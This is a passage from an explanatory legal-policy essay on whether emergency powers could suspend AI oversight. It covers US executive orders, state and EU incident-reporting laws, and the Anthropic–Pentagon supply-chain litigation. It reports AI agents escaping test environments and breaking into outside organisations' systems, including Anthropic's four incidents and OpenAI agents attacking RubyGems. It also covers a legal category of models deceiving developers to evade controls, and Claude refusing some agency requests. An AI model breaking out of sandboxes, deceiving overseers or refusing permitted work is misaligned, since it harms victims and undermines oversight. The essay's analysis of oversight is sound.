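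Opponents say the findings were untrue. In Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026), a lawyer for one of the environmental groups suing over the exemptions writes that some of the coal stations had already reported emissions low enough to comply. In October 2025 the EPA concluded that coke plants would not have significant immediate difficulty meeting their new standards. Six weeks later Trump found that the technology to meet them was unavailable. The lawyer also points out that many of the waived requirements for chemical and coke plants were for routine work such as checking for leaks, which needs no new technology. Lipton and Joselow, who reviewed more than 10,000 pages of documents, found that the equipment was readily available and that companies had given little detail to support their security claims.

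The government mainly argues in court that judges may not examine the findings at all, because Congress left them to the president. The Court showed DeWitt the same deference, but here Congress wrote the conditions for the exemption into the statute. The government's position on review also goes further than the wartime one, since even in *Korematsu* the Court claimed to apply rigid scrutiny. The government has also argued that the groups lack standing, the right to sue that comes from having suffered a concrete injury, because they have not shown harm from every exempted site.

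A government can reasonably find that technology is unavailable when it concerns a filter that nobody sells yet. It could make a similar finding about an AI safety test that no one has worked out how to run, but would find it very hard to justify one about incident reporting, which requires little more than a form and someone to read it.

In February 2026, more than a year before the coal exemption was due to start, the EPA repealed parts of the rule from which the coal stations had been exempted. According to Mealey's *EPA Repeals Air Emissions Rule; Suit Challenging Exemption Proclamation In Limbo* (2026), the government then told the court that the lawsuit over the exemption was moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. An administration may repeal a rule if it follows the required procedure, which includes public comment. But if the court accepts the government's argument, the coal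 stations will have escaped the repealed limits without a judge deciding whether the president's two findings were true.

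## Which AI rules could an emergency suspend?

Trump could exempt coal-fired power stations because Congress had set binding limits and included a clause that let the president lift them. Congress has done neither for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of December 2026, most federal oversight of the companies that build them is voluntary, so a president can drop it without declaring an emergency. California and the European Union require developers to report serious AI failures, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. A US president has no ordinary power to suspend these requirements.

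### Federal oversight by consent

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

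According to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026), Trump had withdrawn a draft in May that reportedly allowed 90 days. The signed order states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement, because he relied on no statute that would support it. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court.

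The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists ways a voluntary review could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the problem.

Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework for these reviews. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Conner regards the scheme as licensing in practice, and some lawyers also doubt that it will stay voluntary. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order does not mention consequences for refusing, which leaves agencies room to create incentives.

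Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, explains how federal purchasing could make a voluntary review mandatory in practice. An agency might first favour bidders whose models have gone through the review, and later refuse to buy from anyone else. Similarly, the government's security programme for cloud services began as guidance, soon became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and eventually became law.

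Trump and six companies signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four commitments: each company should have internal controls on what its models can do, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. None of these commitments requires a company to tell the government about a failure.

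In early December, the companies set deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form the teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies promised only to "aim" for a board committee meeting by then, according to the wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They set no date for the auditors to finish. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

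Congress could replace these promises with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The power to block a model might be useful in an emergency, but it would restrain developers, whereas a suspension would release them from duties. None of the three has passed, and the final wording would determine whether a president could waive the duties they impose in an emergency.

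### The duties that bind

California's law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
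- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

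These definitions leave out many near misses. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Under SB 53, a developer would probably not have to report a similar break-in unless it injured someone, came from a catastrophic risk or involved serious deception.

New York's RAISE Act has the same list of incidents but a much shorter deadline. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 to bring the act closer to California's law, and that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office before they develop, deploy or operate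 a frontier model in New York. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the model does not have to pass a safety test.

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for the first report, depending on the harm.

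| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in the act |
| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
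| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so if a developer sells the same model to an army and to the public, the public version remains subject to the act. The act's emergency derogation does not help such a developer either, because it concerns the approval of high-risk systems, not the duties on general-purpose models.

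### What a declaration unlocks

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares an emergency gains only the emergency powers that Congress has granted in other statutes. The Brennan Center has counted more than 120 such powers. The president must publish the declaration, send it to Congress and name the statutes he intends to use. The act does not define an emergency.

An emergency ends after a year unless the president ends it sooner or renews it. To renew it, the president must publish a notice and inform Congress during the 90 days before the anniversary. Presidents have renewed some emergencies for decades.

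Congress can end an emergency too, but this has become much harder. Under the original National Emergencies Act, the two houses could do it without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not use such votes to control the executive, so Congress amended the act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. In 2019 Congress voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution.

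In an AI emergency, a president would probably turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Trump used to impose his 2025 tariffs. The act applies only when there is an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president may then investigate, regulate or block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. For example, he could forbid an American cloud company from renting computing power to a foreign AI laboratory that was helping an attacker.

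The act fits other AI emergencies badly. If an American company lost control of its own model, the threat might have no foreign source. The act is also mainly meant to let the president restrict dealings with foreigners, so it is a poor basis for releasing American companies from a duty to report to a U.S. state.

Developers would get more help from a clause that protects people from liability for what they do, or fail to do, in good faith while relying on an order under the act. If a president lawfully ordered a developer to keep details of an attack secret, and the developer missed a reporting deadline because it obeyed, it could cite this clause in its defence. Its defence would be much weaker if the president had merely announced that reporting was optional, because it could have filed the report without disobeying anyone.

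When Congress wants a president to be able to suspend a statute, it writes that power into the statute. The Davis-Bacon Act requires contractors on federal construction projects to pay locally prevailing wages, and it lets the president suspend its provisions during a national emergency. President George W. Bush used this power in 2005 in areas hit by Hurricane Katrina. Congress would not have needed to include it if an emergency declaration already let a president suspend any law.

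In the English Bill of Rights of 1689, Parliament declared that the Crown could not suspend laws without Parliament's consent. The US Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed".

A president may still get much the same result as suspending a federal law by not enforcing it. A 2024 statute required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business, and made it illegal for app stores to carry TikTok if the owner did not sell. In January 2025 Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the statute, and he extended the order several times. Attorney General Pam Bondi told Apple, Google and other companies that they had incurred no liability, reasoning that the statute could not override the president's national security powers.

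Trump did this without declaring an emergency. If Congress passed one of the AI bills, a later president could treat its duties the same way. Companies would then have to decide whether to trust the president's promise not to enforce the law, since a different administration might try to enforce it against them. State officials and the European Commission would not have to follow the president's instructions.

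### If a president excused developers from reporting

Suppose hackers use AI to attack the power grid. The president declares an emergency and announces that developers need not report incidents until the emergency ends.

The announcement would have almost no legal effect at the federal level, because neither Executive Order 14409 nor the accord requires incident reports. Companies that had been sending them voluntarily would remain free to continue or stop. The president could also end the 30-day reviews by revoking his order, and outsiders would have little chance of stopping him in court because the order gives them no enforceable rights. If a company's contract with an agency required reports, the company would still have to send them unless the agency waived the requirement, which it generally could.

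The executive has already cut back part of this oversight without declaring an emergency. According to Tillipman, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models under voluntary agreements since 2024. By May 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and had completed more than 40 assessments. A week after Trump signed the June order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The centre continued testing models.

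The voluntary design also weakens a president's case for an emergency suspension on grounds of speed. No federal AI regulator can make a developer wait for a review, so a declaration would speed up little. A supporter of the present system could fairly say that it already gives the executive the flexibility that advocates of wartime deference want. A critic could reply that federal law would not require the reviews to continue when officials found them inconvenient.

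The announcement would have no effect on the EU's rules. A developer that offered its model in Europe would still have to report serious incidents there, and the European Commission could fine it if it stopped. The company could challenge the fine in the EU's courts, but the president's permission would not excuse its failure to report. If the president went further and forbade American companies to send such reports to foreign authorities, they could not obey both him and the EU. He would need separate legal authority for that order.

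California's reporting duty would also continue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only against developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If one of these developers relied on the president's announcement and failed to report, the attorney general could sue, and the company would cite the announcement in its defence. The federal government could also sue California first and ask a judge to block the law. From January, New York's attorney general could bring similar cases. Members of the public could not sue for the penalties in either state, so whether the announcement was tested in court would depend largely on whether state officials were willing to sue.

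Even so, state officials might hear about an incident that a developer concealed. Members of the public can also report potential incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers (California Governor's Office, 2025). Under SB 53, a developer may not punish employees responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority. The president's announcement would not remove that protection.

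### Can a president override a state law?

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. When a federal rule displaces a state one, lawyers call it preemption. The federal rule is normally a statute or an agency regulation issued under one, so a president ordinarily needs Congress to displace a state law.

The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of several Mexican citizens because police had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but Texas refused, and the justices sided with Texas 6–3. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that Bush had strong foreign policy reasons but used Jackson's categories from the steel case to conclude that the president could not turn the ruling into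 binding domestic law by himself.

Trump has so far mostly opposed state AI laws through other institutions. His December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), presents American leadership in AI as a matter of national and economic security. According to DWT, the order directs agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the California and New York laws could be prime targets. His later policy framework calls for federal preemption of state laws on AI development. Duball reports that states kept passing AI rules despite earlier attempts in Congress to preempt them.

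The best precedent for presidential power is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), which concerned another California disclosure law. The law required insurers to reveal details of policies that they or related companies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their families could make claims. Meanwhile, President Bill Clinton made agreements with Germany and other governments that favoured voluntary settlements. The Court struck down the law by five votes to four because it interfered with the president's foreign policy, although Congress had not passed a statute that displaced the state law.

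A president could argue that an AI emergency caused by a foreign attacker is also a matter of foreign policy. Incident reports might describe weaknesses that the attacker could use, and each state that collected them would be another target for hackers. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal databases of sensitive model details could attract malicious actors, and the same risk applies to state databases. A president might also reasonably want one national authority to receive reports during an attack.

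But the president in *Garamendi* had made formal agreements with foreign governments, and the Court in *Medellín* stressed how narrow that line of cases was. SB 53 also exempts California's reports from the state's public records law and requires officials to "strongly consider" national security before passing them on. A court could therefore ask why the president needed to stop the reports altogether when California and the federal government could agree on a more secure way to send them.

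If criminals inside the United States carried out the attack, or an American developer's mistake caused the danger, the president could not rely on *Garamendi* in the same way. He would be regulating companies at home without authorization from Congress, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills.

SB 53's own exceptions give the federal government easier ways around the reporting duty. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. An agency could hire a developer for classified work and forbid it to disclose failures to anyone outside the programme. The developer would then have to report only the incidents that the contract did not cover. The California and New York laws also exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so some harm from the government's own use of a model could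 go unreported.

Another route depends on California, which may designate a federal reporting standard as equivalent to its own. A developer that follows the federal standard then counts as complying with SB 53. If a president later suspended that standard, developers might argue that they owed California no reports until the state revoked the designation. The contract exception requires no such designation, and a federal agency can use it for one developer at a time, without a declared emergency or a public announcement.

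## What happened when AI was called a security matter in 2026?

Under Executive Order 14409, federal reviews of AI models are voluntary, but in 2026 the government also used security powers to restrict AI developers. Its longest dispute has been with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Two federal courts have reached opposite results in that dispute on largely the same facts, so it is a good test of how American judges now treat security claims about AI.

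### Two limits on military use

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks a target by itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not regard these terms as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

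That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal attacks reliably, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

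Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. This is a reasonable worry, since a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will carry out the tasks it is given.

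On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

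The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael completed on 2 March. Hegseth made his formal determination the next day. Roosevelt, too, had approved the wartime removal before he had DeWitt's finding of necessity. In the memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

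### Two laws about sabotage

Hegseth relied on two statutes that let him exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems. Neither requires a declared emergency. Under both, he had to find that the exclusion was necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
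| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Notice and a chance to respond before the decision, except in urgent cases |
| Court that ruled on it in 2026 | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which alone may review it |

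In section 4713, Congress addressed the argument that emergencies require speed without removing the supplier's chance to respond. An official may "temporarily delay" notice if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but must give the supplier notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable after dealing with the urgent problem.

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations separately, and did so on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked the designation under section 3252. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the administration then removed the label and took steps to let government employees and contractors continue using Claude. The government appealed, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026).

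### Refusing a stay during a conflict

Anthropic also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the exclusion under section 4713 while the case continued. Three judges refused in an order of 8 April, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They called the legal questions "novel and difficult", left them for later, and compared the harm each side would suffer in the meantime.

The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could not recover. But they noted Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of its customers would be unaffected, and some evidence that refusing the Pentagon had won the company business. A stay, however, would have forced the military to keep using a supplier it did not want. The judges described the choice as between "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" and "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active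 military conflict". They cited *Trump v. Hawaii* to support their reluctance to override security judgments.

The judges were in effect applying the error-cost premise. A mistake in Anthropic's favour could endanger a military operation, while a mistake against it would only cost the company revenue. The comparison would favour an order suspending safety tests or incident reports much less, because wrongly upholding it could also harm members of the public, and some of that harm could be physical and irreversible.

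The judges did look beyond the Pentagon's word, though. They told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivery, and they scheduled a hearing within six weeks. But they took far longer to rule than the Supreme Court had taken to settle the steel seizure. Their ruling on the exclusion came on 25 September, almost seven months after Hegseth's determination, and the exclusion stayed in force in the meantime.

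### The California judgment

Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. She accepted that judges owe the government deference on "weighty issues of national security", but she still examined what officials had known and done. She called the record "slim". The government's whole rationale was in the four pages Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban.

By then the government had also retreated from its main technical claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once it was running on military systems. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence on this. Once a model is delivered, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it to do. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it in operations. The two limits on military use existed only in the contract, and Anthropic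 had no technical way to enforce them.

Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin concluded that officials' only remaining reason to single out Anthropic was distrust, based largely on the company's public criticism of them.

Lin also thought the officials' behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, officials began discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model, for cyber defence.

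The government could reply that officials may keep negotiating with a supplier they distrust, because an agreement might remove the danger. It could add that an agency might want Anthropic's help finding software flaws without wanting Claude in a weapons system. But neither reply explains why the record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, which the statute required Hegseth to consider.

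Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. She also held that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing business with it. She rejected a separation-of-powers claim and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Like Justice Murphy in *Korematsu*, Lin checked the stated reason against the dates and the officials' own conduct. But she had far more evidence than he did, because the government had to produce its internal record in the lawsuit.

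### The appeals court's answer

A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In the final opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

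Both courts knew about these incidents but interpreted them differently. Lin discussed a 2025 case in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. After an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in the overseas operation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Lin saw no sign of sabotage in either incident. Katsas did not need to find any, because he read the statute as covering a supplier that openly restricts its product.

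Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes Katsas's reasoning in detail. He read "manipulate" to include any control over how a product works. He accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". When Anthropic pointed out that it had no kill switch, he answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon would need new versions because it could not use AI systems "trapped in amber".

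Katsas also accepted Hegseth's reason for excluding Claude altogether. Examining every possible use by every main contractor would have brought "delay, expense, and uncertainty", so Hegseth could choose a "clean break". The *Korematsu* majority had likewise upheld a broad measure on the ground that the army could not examine people one at a time. The stakes for Anthropic were far smaller, since it stood to lose contracts rather than its freedom.

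On free speech, the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) prints the free speech part of the majority opinion. Katsas noted that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a large contract and tried to expand the relationship, even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Officials acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term, so he found that the refusal, not the advocacy, had caused the exclusion.

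The timeline partly supports him. Anthropic's two limits were also old and had caused no trouble before, and Hegseth's demand that the company remove them was new. But Michael's memo listed the company's hostility in the press among the things that had raised the risk, which supports Lin. The officials may well have had both motives. It is harder to say whether they would have gone as far against a supplier that refused the same terms quietly.

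### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson thought that the statute did not cover Anthropic. She read "manipulate" alongside the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes her conclusion that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". A contractor that openly enforces limits in its contract is not doing this. Because this reading was enough to decide the case for Anthropic, she did not address the free speech claim.

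The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes her as arguing that Anthropic fell within the definition of a supply-chain risk. This is the opposite of her position, probably because someone left out the word "not".

Henderson also worried that, under the majority's reading, any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". That would give the executive leverage over developers well beyond this case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. But the text gives the majority some support, since section 4713 refers to "any person" while the older law refers to "an adversary". Katsas relied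 on that kind of difference when he said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

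The exclusion under section 4713 stands for now, so the Pentagon may not buy Claude and contractors may not use it in their Pentagon work. Lin's judgment set aside the other designation and the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. Appeals in both cases could take years.

### What each court asked for

| | Northern California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | A specific reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its model | Anthropic's ability to restrict Claude, its past refusals and the dispute over an operation |
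| Urgency | The government had not shown any | A need to move quickly justified a later hearing |
| Unpredictable models | All such models share the problem, so it did not justify singling out Anthropic | Uncertainty about whether Claude would perform supported the exclusion |

The statutes' different wording explains much of the first row. Under a law about sabotage by an adversary, a judge needs evidence of hostile intent, but under a law about any control a supplier might use to deny a function, Anthropic's open refusal is itself evidence. A legislature could therefore get courts to test an emergency exemption much more closely by defining the danger narrowly.

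The statutes explain less of the disagreement about urgency, because both courts also applied the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Hegseth made his determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March, after it had sued. Anthropic then asked Hegseth to reconsider. Foretek (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, which led Anthropic to file a second petition.

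Katsas held that even if Hegseth had been wrong to skip the advance notice, the error was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its case and lost. He therefore did not have to decide whether the situation met the statute's test of urgency. Under this reasoning, an official who skips the notice without good reason risks very little. The official can hold the hearing later, before the same department, and cite his own rejection of the supplier's arguments as proof that an earlier hearing would have changed nothing.

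Hegseth's timetable also makes the claim of urgency harder to accept. He allowed up to six months to phase Claude out, and Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could hardly regard the company as an immediate danger while requiring it to keep supplying the model. The government could fairly answer that software takes time to replace and that new contracts had to stop at once. But giving Anthropic a week or two to respond before the decision would have delayed the end of the phase-out only slightly.

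The third row matters most for AI oversight. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke mainly of trust and the possibility that Anthropic would set "new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas suggested that the Pentagon would have a concern even without a kill switch, because "the model is unpredictable". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that he and Judge Neomi Rao also questioned whether they could lawfully second-guess Hegseth.

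A judge is poorly placed to tell the military that it must rely on a model whose behavior nobody can fully predict, and this is a real argument for deference. But Lin is also right to object that a reason applying equally to every model cannot explain why officials excluded only one supplier.

Unpredictability is a much weaker reason to exempt models from testing. Buyers and regulators use tests to reduce their uncertainty about a model, and the Pentagon itself tests each new version of Claude before using it. A government that defended the exclusion of Claude because models are unpredictable would find it awkward to argue later that developers could release models untested. It could still argue that an untested model was less dangerous than having no defence against an attack, but it would need evidence about both dangers.

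### Added controls and a future exemption

In June 2026 the government required licences for two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That requirement has ended, but limits on the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed. Here the government used security as a reason to create AI oversight.

The Pentagon dispute also ended with more government control over a developer, but officials penalised Anthropic to remove limits it had placed on them. Those limits were a supplier's terms for its customer, not outside checks on a developer, so lifting them would not have suspended AI oversight as such. Still, Hegseth treated a safeguard as an obstacle to defence, and an official could come to see a state's testing or reporting rule the same way.

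A few decisions by one administration in a single year cannot show what a future government would do. The same officials might restrict developers that refuse their terms and exempt those that cooperate. Henderson's warning about leverage makes this plausible, since a developer that fears a designation has a reason to accept the government's terms, and the deal could include an exemption.

Government lawyers defending such an exemption could cite the D.C. Circuit's deference to security assessments, but that ruling would not give them legal authority for the exemption. Section 4713 lets agencies decide what not to buy, and even Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. An exemption would instead release companies from duties they owe to other people, and neither statute Hegseth used authorizes that.

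Anthropic saw the documents behind its designation only after it sued. Lin could compare the officials' reasons with their emails because both sides had submitted evidence. If an exemption left nobody with a reason to sue, a judge might never see a similar four-page memo.

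## Who holds the evidence about AI risk?

In 1942 the army, the navy and the FBI held most of the facts about the danger on the West Coast. Judges had some reason to think the executive knew more than they did, even though officials misreported some of those facts. An official who declared an AI emergency would have a weaker claim to deference, because private companies hold most of the evidence about what their models can do and how they go wrong.

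### A map of the evidence

A developer can study a model from the start of its training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's training processes, the chance that its models have hidden abilities, and its monitoring of the models its staff use. Anthropic redacted the public copy. OpenAI describes monitoring the full record of a model's actions and written reasoning. It also checks a model's alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended) before employees may use it.

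Developers also hold most records of incidents, but they can overlook what is in them. Anthropic learned of the first three of its four break-ins into outside systems by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth break-in, from January. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

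Outsiders sometimes find incidents themselves. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) reports that independent researchers recently discovered a May attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems.

| Who | What they can learn for themselves | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Training, internal tests, monitoring logs, many incidents | Damage outside their own systems, attackers' plans |
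| Government testers | The results of their own tests | The model, and how the developer trained it |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer's records and staff reveal to them | Access, and permission to publish confidential details |
| Intelligence agencies | Foreign programmes and attackers | Flaws in American companies' models |
| Victims and independent researchers | Break-ins and other visible damage | Which model caused it, and why |

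Intelligence agencies have the best claim to deference on foreign AI programmes. Anyone can test a Chinese model whose developer has published the weights, but only an agency with secret sources is likely to know whether a foreign military plans to use it in an attack. Outsiders cannot easily judge how good that intelligence is. The intelligence also concerns a different subject from most AI oversight, so a president might know a great deal about an attacker but very little about the untested American model officials want to use in response.

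### What security officials know

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks American security officials understand AI better than Congress does. In *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation*, a Marginal Revolution column from the days after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, he writes that the major developers keep security officials informed of their progress. In his account, the companies expect that if officials saw something alarming, they would tell the president and Congress, and stricter rules would follow. This gives the companies a reason to show the government relatively safe products.

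Cowen thinks this informal system has worked relatively well, partly because legislation is slow. He argues that a law passed in 2024 would already be badly out of date, since few outsiders then worried about AI agents that act on their own. But he thinks the system cannot last, because someone will eventually demand a formal answer about what is allowed.

Cowen compares security officials with Congress, so his comparison does not show that they know more than a specialist regulator would. These officials also get much of their information from the companies. If an emergency order told developers that they no longer had to report failures, it would reduce the information that Cowen's system depends on.

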